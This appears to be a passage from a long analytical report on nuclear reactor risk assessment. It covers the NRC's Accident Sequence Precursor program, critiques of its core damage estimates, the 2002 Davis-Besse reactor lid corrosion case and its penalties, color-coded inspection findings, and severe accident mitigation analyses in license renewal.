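Outsiders can compare the calculated accident frequencies with events at the plants, even without the licensees' working models. Core damage accidents are too rare for a useful comparison, but every year pumps fail, storms cut off grid power and operators close the wrong valves. In the Accident Sequence Precursor program, analysts working for the NRC identify the events that could have led to core damage, calculate how close each came to causing it, and publish the results.

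The program grew out of the Lewis committee's 1978 recommendation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory took on the work, and the NRC issued its formal order in June 1979, ten weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, writes that the accident made it urgent to find out whether "other potential TMIs were lurking about".

Publishing the Reactor Safety Study arguably improved accountability by leading to the program, because the Lewis committee reviewed the study only after members of Congress objected to it. But the NRC might have started a similar program after Three Mile Island anyway.

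### From an event report to a probability

Licensees must send the NRC a licensee event report whenever a plant departs from the terms of its license or a safety function fails or degrades. Sattison considers compliance almost complete, because inspectors stationed at every plant would notice a missing report and the penalties are severe. Analysts first screen the reports with a checklist. Licensees filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24.

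If the plant had an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, the analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They also look for faults that overlapped in time, because two minor faults can be serious together.

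For either calculation, analysts enter the event into the NRC's own PSA model of the plant. They set the equipment that failed as failed in the model and give the equipment that worked its usual probability of failing. An event that ended safely can therefore have a CCDP well above zero.

In this example with fictitious numbers, a plant has two emergency diesel generators. A storm cuts off the grid, and one generator does not start. The other one works, but the model gives it a 3 in 100 chance of failing. Had it failed, the operators would have relied on a steam-driven pump until workers restored power, and that would have failed 2 times in 100. The CCDP is:

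3/100 × 2/100 = 600 in a million.

If both generators had started, the analysts would have used the chance that both fail, which is 2 in 1,000 in this example:

2/1,000 × 2/100 = 40 in a million.

Now suppose that there was no storm, but that workers testing a generator discover it has been broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year. The plant loses grid power 4 times in 100 reactor-years, so the chance of a loss during those 73 days was 8 in 1,000. The fault would have raised the CCDP of such a loss from 40 to 600 in a million. The increase in core damage probability is:

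8/1,000 × (600 − 40)/1,000,000 = 4.5 in a million.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a description on the agency's website, gives these thresholds:

| Calculated probability | Label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor |
| At least 100 in a million | Important precursor |
| At least 1,000 in a million | Significant precursor |

The broken generator is a precursor, but it would not have been one if workers had found the fault within 16 days.

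Initiating events face a higher threshold at some plants. The analysts calculate the CCDP of a reference event in which the plant permanently loses its normal feedwater and condenser but all its safety equipment is intact. If that CCDP exceeds 1 in a million, it becomes the plant's threshold. The rule keeps routine shutdowns off the list, but it also means that the level of risk at which an event counts as a precursor varies by plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its grid power. The analysts calculated a CCDP of 6 in a million and rejected the event because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. Four months later, they accepted a loss of grid power at South Texas Unit 1 as a precursor, with a CCDP of 4 in a million.

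### The first study and the Reactor Safety Study

The first results appeared in June 1982 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 through 1979 and chose 529 for detailed review. They identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant, with a CCDP of at least about 1 in 1,000. Human error contributed to 38 percent of the significant precursors.

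Dividing the sum of the probabilities by 432 reactor-years of operation gave an estimated core damage frequency (CDF) of 1,700 to 4,500 per million reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 50.

Three events dominated the sum. Minarick and Kukielka gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, because core damage had occurred. They gave 0.39 to the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and 0.25 to a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where a failure of instruments let the steam generators run dry. At the top of their range, the probabilities must have added up to:

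4,500/1,000,000 × 432 = 1.94.

The three events make up 1.64 of that. The remaining 0.30 alone would give a core damage frequency of about 700 in a million, still 14 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center responsible for the work, warned in the preface that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. He expected readers to compare it with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate and thought the difference might well not be statistically significant.

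Comparing individual inputs was more informative than comparing the totals. Most of the failure rates that Minarick and Kukielka derived from the event reports were within a factor of ten of those in the Reactor Safety Study. The two estimates for loss of grid power were almost identical, at about 4 per 100 reactor-years. But Minarick and Kukielka estimated that auxiliary feedwater, the backup system that supplies water to the steam generators in a pressurized water reactor, failed about 1,100 times in a million demands, while the Reactor Safety Study had estimated 37. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, recalculated the rate and got 215, which was still almost six times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

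### How much credit to give for repairs

INPO published a detailed critique in September 1982. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) summarized the critique and assessed both sides in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. They worked for Science Applications, the contractor that also employed Minarick and Kukielka, so their review was less independent than its title suggests.

INPO's reviewers used information beyond the event reports and rejected 14 of the 52 significant events. For nearly every event they re-evaluated, they calculated a lower probability than Minarick and Kukielka had. Most of the difference came from judgments about whether workers could have repaired or replaced the failed equipment in time. Minarick and Kukielka allowed only three values for the chance that a repair would fail: 0.1 if the operators could easily fix the problem from the control room, 0.5 if someone had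 to go to the equipment, and 1 if no quick repair was possible. INPO's reviewers often used 0.1 or 0.01 where Minarick and Kukielka had used 1.

The Browns Ferry fire shows how such judgments multiply:

| Chance of failure during the fire | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure pumps supply no water | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Operators cannot lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure pumps supply no water | 0.1 | 0.01 |
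| Core damage | 0.39 | Less than 0.0036 |

The first two rows account for most of the result. They multiply to 0.25 for Minarick and Kukielka and to 0.003 for INPO.

INPO had some grounds for optimism, because the operators had several ways of getting water into the reactor that they never needed, including pumps at the neighboring unit, according to an account of the fire reproduced by Basin and colleagues. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, argued against this optimism because workers had fetched cable from a warehouse and improvised power connections to pumps that were not emergency equipment. Nobody was required to keep spare cable in stock or test those pumps to safety standards, and a single mistake could have used up the little time available. The operators prevented core damage, but one success does not show whether the risk was 39 percent or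 below 1 percent.

Basin and colleagues concluded that the method was good enough to rank events, but that its probabilities were only indicators. They thought comparing the overall CDF with a PSA result had "no real meaning". But the rankings also depended on the disputed judgments. INPO put the Rancho Seco event at less than 0.00036, hundreds of times lower than Minarick and Kukielka's estimate, and moved it from third place to sixteenth.

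### Adding up near misses

Critics also objected to summing the probabilities. The reasoning for the sum is that if 100 events each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage, an analyst should expect one accident among them, whether or not one happened. INPO questioned adding an actual accident to the probabilities of accidents that had not happened.

NRC licensing staff agreed that assigning Three Mile Island a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 1 biased the estimate. The relief valve that stuck open there might have closed, so the same initial fault would not always have led to core damage. For consistency with other events, an analyst would base the accident's CCDP on how it began. One accident in 432 reactor-years is by itself a rate of about 2,300 per million reactor-years, the same figure Sattison gives as the first study's estimate.

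Double counting is harder to see. Suppose that a plant loses grid power 4 times in 100 years, that its only backup is out of order 1 percent of the time, and that it suffers core damage if it has neither. In 1,000 years the plant loses grid power 40 times, each time with a CCDP of 1 in 100:

40 × 1/100 = 0.4 accidents.

The backup is out of order for 10 of those years, and in each of them there is a 4 in 100 chance of losing grid power:

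10 × 4/100 = 0.4 accidents.

Either calculation is correct alone, but both cover the same accidents, so an analyst who adds the result for initiating events to the result for lasting faults gets 0.8, twice the true figure.

Minarick and Kukielka made an approximate allowance for this, but the licensing staff still thought they had counted too much. Minarick told a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the CDF could be a third of the first estimate, according to the subcommittee's minutes (ACRS, 1983). The original calculation had treated failures as independent when they were not.

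Other errors made the estimate too low. When the analysts rechecked a tenth of the reports, they found four precursors they had missed, which suggested that they had found only about 83 percent of all precursors. They had also given a low probability to an event at Davis-Besse in Ohio that closely resembled the accident at Three Mile Island. The method depends on licensees' reports, and Minarick explained that the report on this event had not adequately described how the emergency water injection was cut back.

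For 1980 and 1981, the program's analysts found 58 precursors and estimated a core damage frequency (CDF) of 160 in a million. They attributed the drop from the earlier estimate to safer plants. Their next reports, for 1984 to 1986, grouped precursors by conditional core damage probability (CCDP) and gave no industry-wide CDF.

*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the plain sum with three other estimators, using events from 1990 to 1993, to see how large the upward bias is in practice. The true core damage frequency is unknown, so the comparison can show how much the estimates differ but not how far each is from the true value.

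### A check that uses the thing it checks

A precursor result combines observed events with predicted probabilities. In the storm example, the loss of the grid and the failure of the first generator actually happened, while the failure probabilities of 3 in 100 for the second generator and 2 in 100 for the steam-driven pump come from a PSA. If the PSA understates the pump's failure probability by a factor of ten, the CCDP is also ten times too low. The program therefore tests predictions of how often trouble begins and how often equipment fails, but it is a poor test of predictions about the last defenses, because plants rarely have to use them.

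The first study was in one respect more independent than later ones. Minarick and Kukielka used simple event trees that ignored many differences between plants, but they took failure rates from the event reports where they could and used sources such as the Reactor Safety Study only where they could not. Analysts have since adopted increasingly detailed models, and for events from 1994 onward they have used models of individual plants. Their results fit each plant better, but an error in a plant's model now also affects the check on that plant's predicted risk.

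Events that do not fit a model are more revealing, because they are direct evidence that PSAs are incomplete and do not depend on any calculated probability. Basin and colleagues pointed out that in May 1979 the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey lost its feedwater flow in a way that a then-unpublished PSA of the plant did not include. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30 percent of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

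For years, however, the analysts set aside many potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze or too poorly documented. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 events. In 1992 they identified 27 and set aside 51, and by 1997 they were no longer setting any aside.

Licensees have also reviewed the NRC's calculations before publication since the analysis of the 1992 events. In the same period, analysts began to credit equipment and procedures that licensees had recently added. Both changes probably made the results more accurate, and the second tends to lower them. The number of precursors fell from 27 in 1992 to 16 in 1993, but Sattison warns against reading long-term trends into the reports because the screening rules and models changed so often.

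Lochbaum found that licensees filed 3,861 event reports in 1981 and 372 in 2001, mainly because the NRC had stopped requiring reports on minor problems. A drop in reports is therefore not evidence that plants are having less trouble.

### Results from 2015 to 2025

Hunter lists 10 precursors for 2024. Six involved emergency diesel generators or the ventilation of their rooms, and one faulty generator at Susquehanna counted twice because it affected both reactors. Two of the 10 results were still preliminary when the NRC published the list in April 2025.

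The analysts identified 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of risk, since a single storm can add more than years of minor faults. To track risk, the NRC calculates an annual index of the average risk per plant from all precursors, spreading the risk from each lasting fault over the time the fault existed. The index also shows no significant trend over the decade.

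With about seven precursors a year, only a large change would stand out from chance. The lack of a significant increase therefore cannot establish that licensees' efforts and the NRC's oversight are working, though Hunter interprets it as a sign that they are. Diesel generator failures also show no significant trend over the decade, yet they caused 16 precursors in the last three years, which ties the program's record for such a period.

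The program is most useful for events that inspections do not cover. When NRC inspectors have already rated the risk of a lasting fault, the program's analysts normally adopt that rating. In the ten-year figures, inspection findings accounted for 69 percent of precursors in 2016 but only 51 percent in 2024. The analysts had to find the rest themselves, often because no licensee had done anything wrong. In 2023, for instance, a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah. The NRC first treated this as a risk-significant violation, but later found only a minor violation in the licensee's maintenance instructions and practices, and could not directly attribute the failure to it. The failure therefore had no final risk rating, so the analysts calculated the risk themselves as 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

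The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* on June 16, 2026. The agency also includes significant precursors in its annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. Its letter to Congress for fiscal 2025 stated that no event at a commercial nuclear plant had met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which makes a significant precursor in that period unlikely.

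### Opposite uses of the same data

Outsiders can examine these results more closely than most PSAs. The NRC's public database includes every precursor since the program began, with the final analysis reports. Before the database existed, critics could make their own estimates from the printed reports.

Greenpeace International published a study of nuclear risk calculations, *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues (1989). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had set a target of no more than 100 in a million per reactor-year for severe core damage at existing plants. Hirsch and colleagues added up the six most serious US precursors of 1986 and divided by about 100 reactor-years, which gave 55 in a million. The most serious precursors of 1985 gave 160 in a million, above the target. They acknowledged that the figure varied a great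 deal from year to year. One event, a pipe rupture at Catawba in South Carolina, made up 60 percent of the 1986 total.

They argued that such a sum is always a lower limit because it leaves out sabotage, gross operator errors and defects that appear only under unusual stress. It does leave these out, but double counting pushes the sum upward, so it is not strictly a lower limit.

Their better evidence came from the details of the first study. An analyst at the British Atomic Energy Authority had found that 69 of the 169 precursors involved common-cause failures. In 12 cases the cause was an operator's mistake or a link between safety systems that designers would have had trouble spotting. In another data set, high-pressure injection had failed 4 times in 2,000 tests but once in 4 real emergencies. If the failure rate in tests applied to emergencies, the chance of at least one failure in four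 would be under 1 percent. A single failure is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Lochbaum's later objection about hidden design errors.

A distribution list on the NRC's copy of the Greenpeace study shows that several agency staff members received it. There is no sign that they changed anything in response.

Wheatley and colleagues used precursor data to reach a more favorable conclusion. One of them worked at the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland and the others at a university in Zurich. They estimated that the US CDF fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, to below 100 in a million and perhaps as low as 10 in a million at the best plants. They took this as support for the figures in current PSAs, but that reasoning is partly circular because the CCDPs come from PSA models. They acknowledge that they assumed the precursor analyses were complete, and that the method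 may miss rare accidents beyond what plants are designed to withstand.

The evidence that there was a drop is stronger than the evidence for its size. Readers can confirm from the event descriptions, without relying on a model, that events as serious as the Browns Ferry fire became much rarer.

### Changes at the plants

INPO's critique listed changes that licensees had made after the most serious precursors. Clogged strainers had disabled auxiliary feedwater pumps at Point Beach and Kewaunee in Wisconsin, and the owners removed strainers at both plants. At Turkey Point, three pumps had failed to start because workers had overtightened their packing, so the owner began requiring tests after maintenance. The owner of Haddam Neck in Connecticut changed a steam-driven pump so that it no longer needed alternating-current power. At La Crosse in Wisconsin, the owner added a diesel generator and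 gasoline-powered water pumps after a loss of grid power.

INPO published this list only three months after the first precursor study, and the changes were already in place. The licensees had learned from the events, not from the NRC's calculations or their publication.

The first study also reached the licensing process through a notice that NRC staff prepared for licensing boards. The notice covered more than a dozen plants, including Diablo Canyon in California and Shoreham in New York. Intervenors in these cases may have learned of the study from the notice, but there is no record of a board in these cases acting on a precursor result.

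Lochbaum went further in 2015, calling the program "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". He knew of no precursor analysis that had revealed a problem the NRC or a licensee had not identified months or years earlier, or that had changed when a plant fixed something. The program's early delays support his criticism. Analysts did not start on the events of 1982 and 1983 until 1994 and did not finish until 1997. The NRC now publishes most results within months, but a licensee still has to repair a broken generator long before analysts finish calculating the CCDP.

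His criticism applies to repairs at individual plants. The program can still expose errors in PSAs, as it did with auxiliary feedwater, and give Congress a record of serious events. But a precursor result does not oblige a licensee to respond, as an inspection finding can. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 tested both the inspection system and the precursor program.

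## Davis-Besse and the color-coded inspection findings

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo, Ohio. In late 2001 its licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to keep it running past the NRC's requested inspection deadline, and both the company and the NRC calculated the risk of waiting. The fullest account of the decision is GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit that three members of Congress requested.

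The NRC was worried about the nozzles, metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and hold the drive mechanisms for the control rods. In spring 2001 the licensee of Oconee in South Carolina had found large cracks running around several of them. Such a crack can grow until the nozzle snaps off and coolant escapes through the hole. In August the NRC asked the licensees of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy proposed to do it during its refueling outage at the end of March 2002.

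NRC staff had good reason to expect leaks at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's license allowed no such leaks. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The threat of an order persuaded another company, Dominion, to shut down two reactors for inspection, according to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a July 2002 critique by the advocacy group Nuclear Information and Resource Service.

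FirstEnergy instead offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and dedicate an operator to a critical emergency task. NRC inspectors later learned that this operator would be unlicensed and have other duties. At the decisive meeting on November 28, Brian Sheron, the NRC manager in charge, asked the staff whether they could accept the February date, and three of them objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then. Nobody did, and the NRC dropped the order.

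### The risk of waiting seven weeks

FirstEnergy's analysts began with five similar reactors, where inspections had revealed 16 leaking nozzles in about 15 reactor-years. After allowing for crack growth and for leaks that inspectors might miss, they estimated that a nozzle would break off 2.58 times in 1,000 reactor-years. They put the chance that this would lead to core damage at 2.7 in 1,000:

2.58/1,000 × 2.7/1,000 = 7 in a million per reactor-year.

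NRC staff used the same chance of core damage but gave FirstEnergy no credit for a 1996 inspection that might have caught the cracks. This raised the frequency of a broken nozzle to 34 in 1,000 reactor-years. An NRC analyst then lowered it to 20 in 1,000, on the grounds that the calculation should use a best estimate of crack growth instead of a cautious one:

20/1,000 × 2.7/1,000 = 54 in a million per reactor-year.

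Seven weeks is 0.13 years, so the added probability of core damage was 7 in a million, which the staff rounded down to 5.

GAO and the NRC disagreed about whether this was acceptable. Under its guidelines for license changes, the NRC normally rejects a change that raises the core damage frequency (CDF) by more than 10 in a million per year. GAO compared the 54 in a million with this limit. In its reply, the NRC (2004) argued that the increase should be averaged over the whole year, which reduced it to about 5 in a million. Otherwise, it said, running for seven weeks would look as risky as running for a year.

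The NRC was right that a shorter period means less total risk. But averaging would allow a plant to run in a very dangerous state as long as it did so briefly. The NRC's guidance on relaxing operating requirements suggests a limit of 0.5 in a million on the added probability itself, and the staff's figure was ten times that.

GAO hired three nuclear engineering professors to review the calculation. They criticized the staff for not analyzing its uncertainty, which they thought was large enough to make the result of questionable value. The staff did know the range was wide. On a November 30 briefing slide, reproduced by NIRS, they put the increase in CDF between 1.1 and 130 in a million. The top of that range would have tripled the plant's normal CDF of 66 in a million.

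NRC officials gave GAO conflicting accounts of how much the estimate mattered. Some said they had accepted the February date largely because of it, and one reported ignoring it. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to settle which account was right. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern about what an earlier shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. Chairman Meserve (2003), replying for the Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, accepted part of one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

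### A hole in the reactor lid

After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid, and in March 2002 they found a hole the size of a pineapple. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the coolant in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

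Neither the NRC nor FirstEnergy had included corrosion in its estimate. NRC staff believed the escaping water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. FirstEnergy's analysts had also left out the four nozzles at the center of the lid, which they considered unlikely to crack. Three of those four had cracked, and the hole formed around one of them.

The staff missed a more serious danger, but their estimate of how often a nozzle would break was reasonably close and, if anything, too high. Later NRC work put the frequency at about 10 in 1,000 reactor-years, half the staff's 2001 figure.

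Evidence of that danger was already public. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute had published tests in which dripping boric acid corroded steel much faster at reactor temperatures than at lower ones. When GAO's consultants asked about these results, an NRC official said the staff had not considered them because the institute had never formally submitted the report. The institute explained that the NRC charges a fee for submissions. An engineer at the plant had also shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the lid, but the inspector did not recognize their importance or report them.

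The reasoning behind the delay became public much later. NIRS published its critique, based on internal NRC records and e-mails, five months after the shutdown. The NRC had promised FirstEnergy a written assessment in December 2001 but did not issue it until December 3, 2002, nine months after workers found the hole. The assessment gave the figure of 5 in a million without showing how the staff had calculated it.

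Earlier publication of the agency's files might not have helped outsiders much, because NRC staff had not written down how they calculated the key frequency. GAO's consultants had internal documents and interviewed about a dozen people involved, who gave several different sources for the frequency. The NRC did not explain the figure to the consultants until February 2004, and then only as far as its staff could reconstruct it.

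### Green, white, yellow and red

The NRC has rated inspection findings by color since 2000. If analysts can model a fault, its color depends mainly on how much it raised the plant's CDF:

| Color | Increase in CDF per reactor-year | What one such finding normally brings |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | Routine inspections, while the licensee corrects the problem |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million | An extra inspection of the cause and the correction |
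| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million | A broader inspection that looks for related weaknesses |
| Red | More than 100 in a million | An extensive inspection of the plant's safety programs and management |

Several findings together can bring a stronger response than any one alone. The NRC uses other criteria for problems that a PSA does not cover, such as poor emergency planning.

The NRC issued a preliminary red finding for the damaged lid in February 2003 and made it final in May. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003) concluded that the hole had raised the CDF by more than 100 in a million. FirstEnergy did not contest this. The NRC gave the company 30 days to appeal. It also sent copies of its letter to Ohio officials, a congressman and Lochbaum, but did not invite them to respond.

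Investigators had meanwhile found two more faults. After a large leak, the emergency pumps draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment, and debris could have clogged it. The NRC rated this fault yellow. Debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps, a fault the NRC rated white.

The color system normally rates each fault separately, but these faults were more dangerous together. The damaged lid could have caused a leak, and the other two could have disabled the response to it. The precursor program's analysts considered all three at once. In September, the NRC (2004) announced that the three faults had together raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. Only four events since 1979 had ranked higher.

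The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gives the same total, and its inputs show where most of it comes from. The analysts estimated a 3 in 100 chance that the lid would have failed badly enough that year to cause a large loss of coolant. They gave the sump a 2 in 10 chance of clogging in that event, and put the chance that the pumps could not cope with a clogged sump at 8 in 10:

3/100 × 2/10 × 8/10 = 4.8 in 1,000.

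| Estimate | What it covers | Added risk of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2001 | A broken nozzle, over one year | 7 in a million |
| NRC staff, 2001 | A broken nozzle, over one year | 54 in a million |
| NRC staff, 2001 | A broken nozzle, over seven weeks | 5 in a million |
| NRC red finding, 2003 | The hole in the lid, over one year | More than 100 in a million |
| NRC precursor analysis, 2005 | The lid, nozzles, sump and pumps, over one year | 6,000 in a million |

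Over a full year, the last estimate is about 110 times the staff's 2001 figure. Part of the difference comes from the sump and pumps, which had nothing to do with the decision about the nozzles.

Laboratory tests suggested that the plant had been in less immediate danger. In May, the NRC (2004) reported that the reactor would probably have run safely for several more months. This is compatible with the precursor analysis, because the tests concerned the hole that workers found, while the precursor analysts also considered how much faster it might have grown.

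In 2004 the NRC released a summary of the precursor analysis but withheld the details under the policy it had adopted after September 11, 2001. The public therefore learned the total but could not do the multiplication above. The final analysis is now on the agency's website.

### The penalties

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that FirstEnergy had paid that fine by January 2006, when it agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution for lying to the government about the lid. Prosecutors also charged three people who had worked at the plant. The two payments together were about 6 percent of the cost of the two-year repair outage, which the trade publication ISHN puts at $600 million. The NRC had let the plant restart in March 2004 and continued extra inspections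 through 2009.

Publishing risk results does not appear to have led to these sanctions. FirstEnergy's workers found the hole during an inspection that the NRC had demanded, and the larger penalty was for misleading the agency. Publication also does not explain the NRC's main reforms, such as more thorough inspections of reactor lids. Many of these reforms came from an internal task force that reported in September 2002, before GAO began its audit. In May 2004 the NRC rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, including one for specific guidance on when to shut down a plant.

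### Why licensees' figures are lower

FirstEnergy's 2001 estimate was 13 percent of the NRC's. That gap is typical of those Lochbaum found in 2017 when he compared industry and NRC estimates for two groups of events. The industry's estimates averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten most significant precursors of 1969 to 1979, and 12.7 percent for ten yellow and red findings since 2000. He concluded that the gap had barely narrowed despite better models and far more data, and that the NRC should close it or stop using such studies.

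The first average is misleading because it includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the probability of core damage at 100 percent. The next closest match in that group was below 7 percent, so the other nine could not have averaged 11.8 percent without it. Removing it leaves:

(10 × 11.8 − 100) ÷ 9 = 2 percent.

The industry's figures therefore rose from about 2 percent of the NRC's to about 13 percent. The gap narrowed considerably, though it remained large.

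The way Lochbaum chose his cases also exaggerates the gap. A finding is yellow or red because the NRC's estimate is high, and some high estimates are high by mistake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the NRC and the licensees each estimate the risk of many faults, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 20 in a million. Neither side is biased, and both average 10.5. But among the faults that the NRC put at 20, the licensees' average is still 10.5, about half of the NRC's.

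The sample also leaves out findings that licensees persuaded the NRC to lower to white or green. It may omit cases in which the licensee agreed with the NRC too, because a company that accepts the agency's calculation has little reason to submit its own.

Selection probably does not explain the whole gap. In the fictitious example, the licensee's figure matches the NRC's half the time, so the chance that it would be lower in all ten cases is about 1 in 1,000. In Lochbaum's second group, it was lower every time. The two figures were closest for a 2005 violation at Palo Verde in Arizona, where workers had routinely drained the suction pipes of emergency pumps. The licensee's figure there was half the NRC's. A fairer test would use every finding for which both sides made an estimate, whatever its color.

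A consistent gap does not show which side is right. For the events of the 1970s, the two sides disagreed mainly over how much credit to give for repairs, and at Davis-Besse both left out the corrosion.

The gap between the two estimates can change a finding's color, because each color covers a tenfold range. If the NRC puts a fault at 50 in a million and the licensee puts it at 13 percent of that, the finding is yellow by the NRC's estimate and white by the licensee's. The licensee therefore has a reason to argue for a lower number, and the color depends on whether the NRC accepts the licensee's assumptions.

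### The ratings for 2025

The NRC combines the colors of a plant's findings with other performance measures to place each reactor in one of five public categories. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025. The other five were Hope Creek, South Texas Unit 2, V.C. Summer and both reactors at Watts Bar. They were in the second category because they had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve, and they would receive extra inspections. No reactor was in the three lowest categories, the last of which requires a shutdown.

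A top rating offers only limited reassurance. GAO found that the NRC had consistently considered FirstEnergy a good performer during the years when the lid was probably corroding, and had inspected Davis-Besse less as a result.

It is also hard to tell whether making the ratings public improves safety. A poor rating brings extra inspections as well as publicity, so a plant that improves afterward may be responding to either. Share prices are an unreliable test, because investors often learn of a problem long before the NRC rates it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC issued its final red finding 14 months after the discovery of the hole, when the plant had been shut down for more than a year.

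## Accident mitigation analyses in license renewal cases

Outsiders can get a formal say when a licensee applies to renew its license, which they did not have when the NRC rated the hole at Davis-Besse. A reactor's first license lasts at most 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by up to 20 years at a time. By the end of 2024, the NRC had renewed the licenses of 85 of the 94 operating US reactors at least once, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Garcia, 2026).

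The NRC carries out a safety review and an environmental review of each renewal application. In the safety review, it mainly checks whether the licensee will manage the aging of its equipment. The environmental review is done under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. PSA results are used in the environmental review, in an analysis of severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMAs). A SAMA is a possible change to a plant or its procedures that would make a severe accident less likely or less harmful. The analysis compares the cost of each change with its benefit.

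### A duty that began with a lawsuit

The NRC at first resisted studying such changes so late in a plant's life. In a 1980 policy statement, the Commission said licensees should consider extra accident protection before the operating license stage, when a plant is easier to alter. Limerick Ecology Action, a citizen group opposing the Limerick station in Pennsylvania, took the agency to court and won in 1989.

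*Denial of Petition (PRM 51-7) for Rulemaking* (Travers, 2000) gives the NRC staff's understanding of the ruling. The court held that the agency could not use a policy statement to dispense with SAMAs at every plant and would need a formal rule backed by evidence. The NRC had also argued that severe accidents were too "remote and speculative" to require study, but the court found no basis for that in the agency's record. The court suggested that a single analysis for all plants would be difficult because the plants differ.

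In 1991 the NRC proposed environmental rules for license renewal that left out severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMAs). After considering public comments and the Limerick decision, it reversed itself in the final rule of 1996, which required applicants to consider SAMAs unless NRC staff had already done so for that plant. The same rule declared the probability-weighted consequences of severe accidents small at all plants, so parties could not challenge that conclusion in individual cases. The NRC left mitigation to plant-by-plant review because licensees had not yet finished their Individual Plant Examinations.

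The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organization, petitioned in 1999 to delete the SAMA requirement. Nine utilities wrote in support and one public interest group wrote against. The institute mainly argued that the environmental review should be no broader than the safety review, which covers little besides aging. Travers answered that a renewal authorizes the whole plant to run for another 20 years, whatever the safety review covers. The institute also argued that the law lets an agency ignore very unlikely accidents. Travers agreed in principle but said the NRC had still not built a record showing that severe accidents were that unlikely.

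The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff agreed with the Nuclear Energy Institute that a new rule could lawfully remove severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMAs) from individual license renewal reviews. But the NRC would first need an analysis covering all plants. The staff expected this to take three years, about two staff-years of work and $700,000, with no assurance of success. Several worthwhile improvements had already been identified in the first renewal reviews, at Calvert Cliffs and Arkansas Nuclear One. The staff recommended denying the institute's petition, and the requirement to consider SAMAs in individual renewals stayed in force.

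The citizen group's victory changed what the NRC had to do, but it resulted from the right to sue rather than from an error found in a published PSA. It became important for disclosure later, because each SAMA analysis contained risk figures that outsiders could dispute.

### From accident frequencies to dollars

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis Guidance Document* (2005) describes the industry's standard method. The applicant starts with the plant's own PSA, which supplies the core damage frequency (CDF) and the frequency of each type of radioactive release. A Level 3 calculation then estimates the harm from each release within 50 miles.

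Applicants usually do this step with a computer code called MACCS2, which the Commission described in the NRC's 2012 *Memorandum and Order* on the Pilgrim plant. One module uses a year of hourly weather data to calculate how much of each radioactive substance would reach each part of a circular grid around the plant. A second uses population and evacuation data to estimate doses in the first seven days. The third covers up to 30 years and adds the costs of relocating people, decontaminating land and losing farms and other property.

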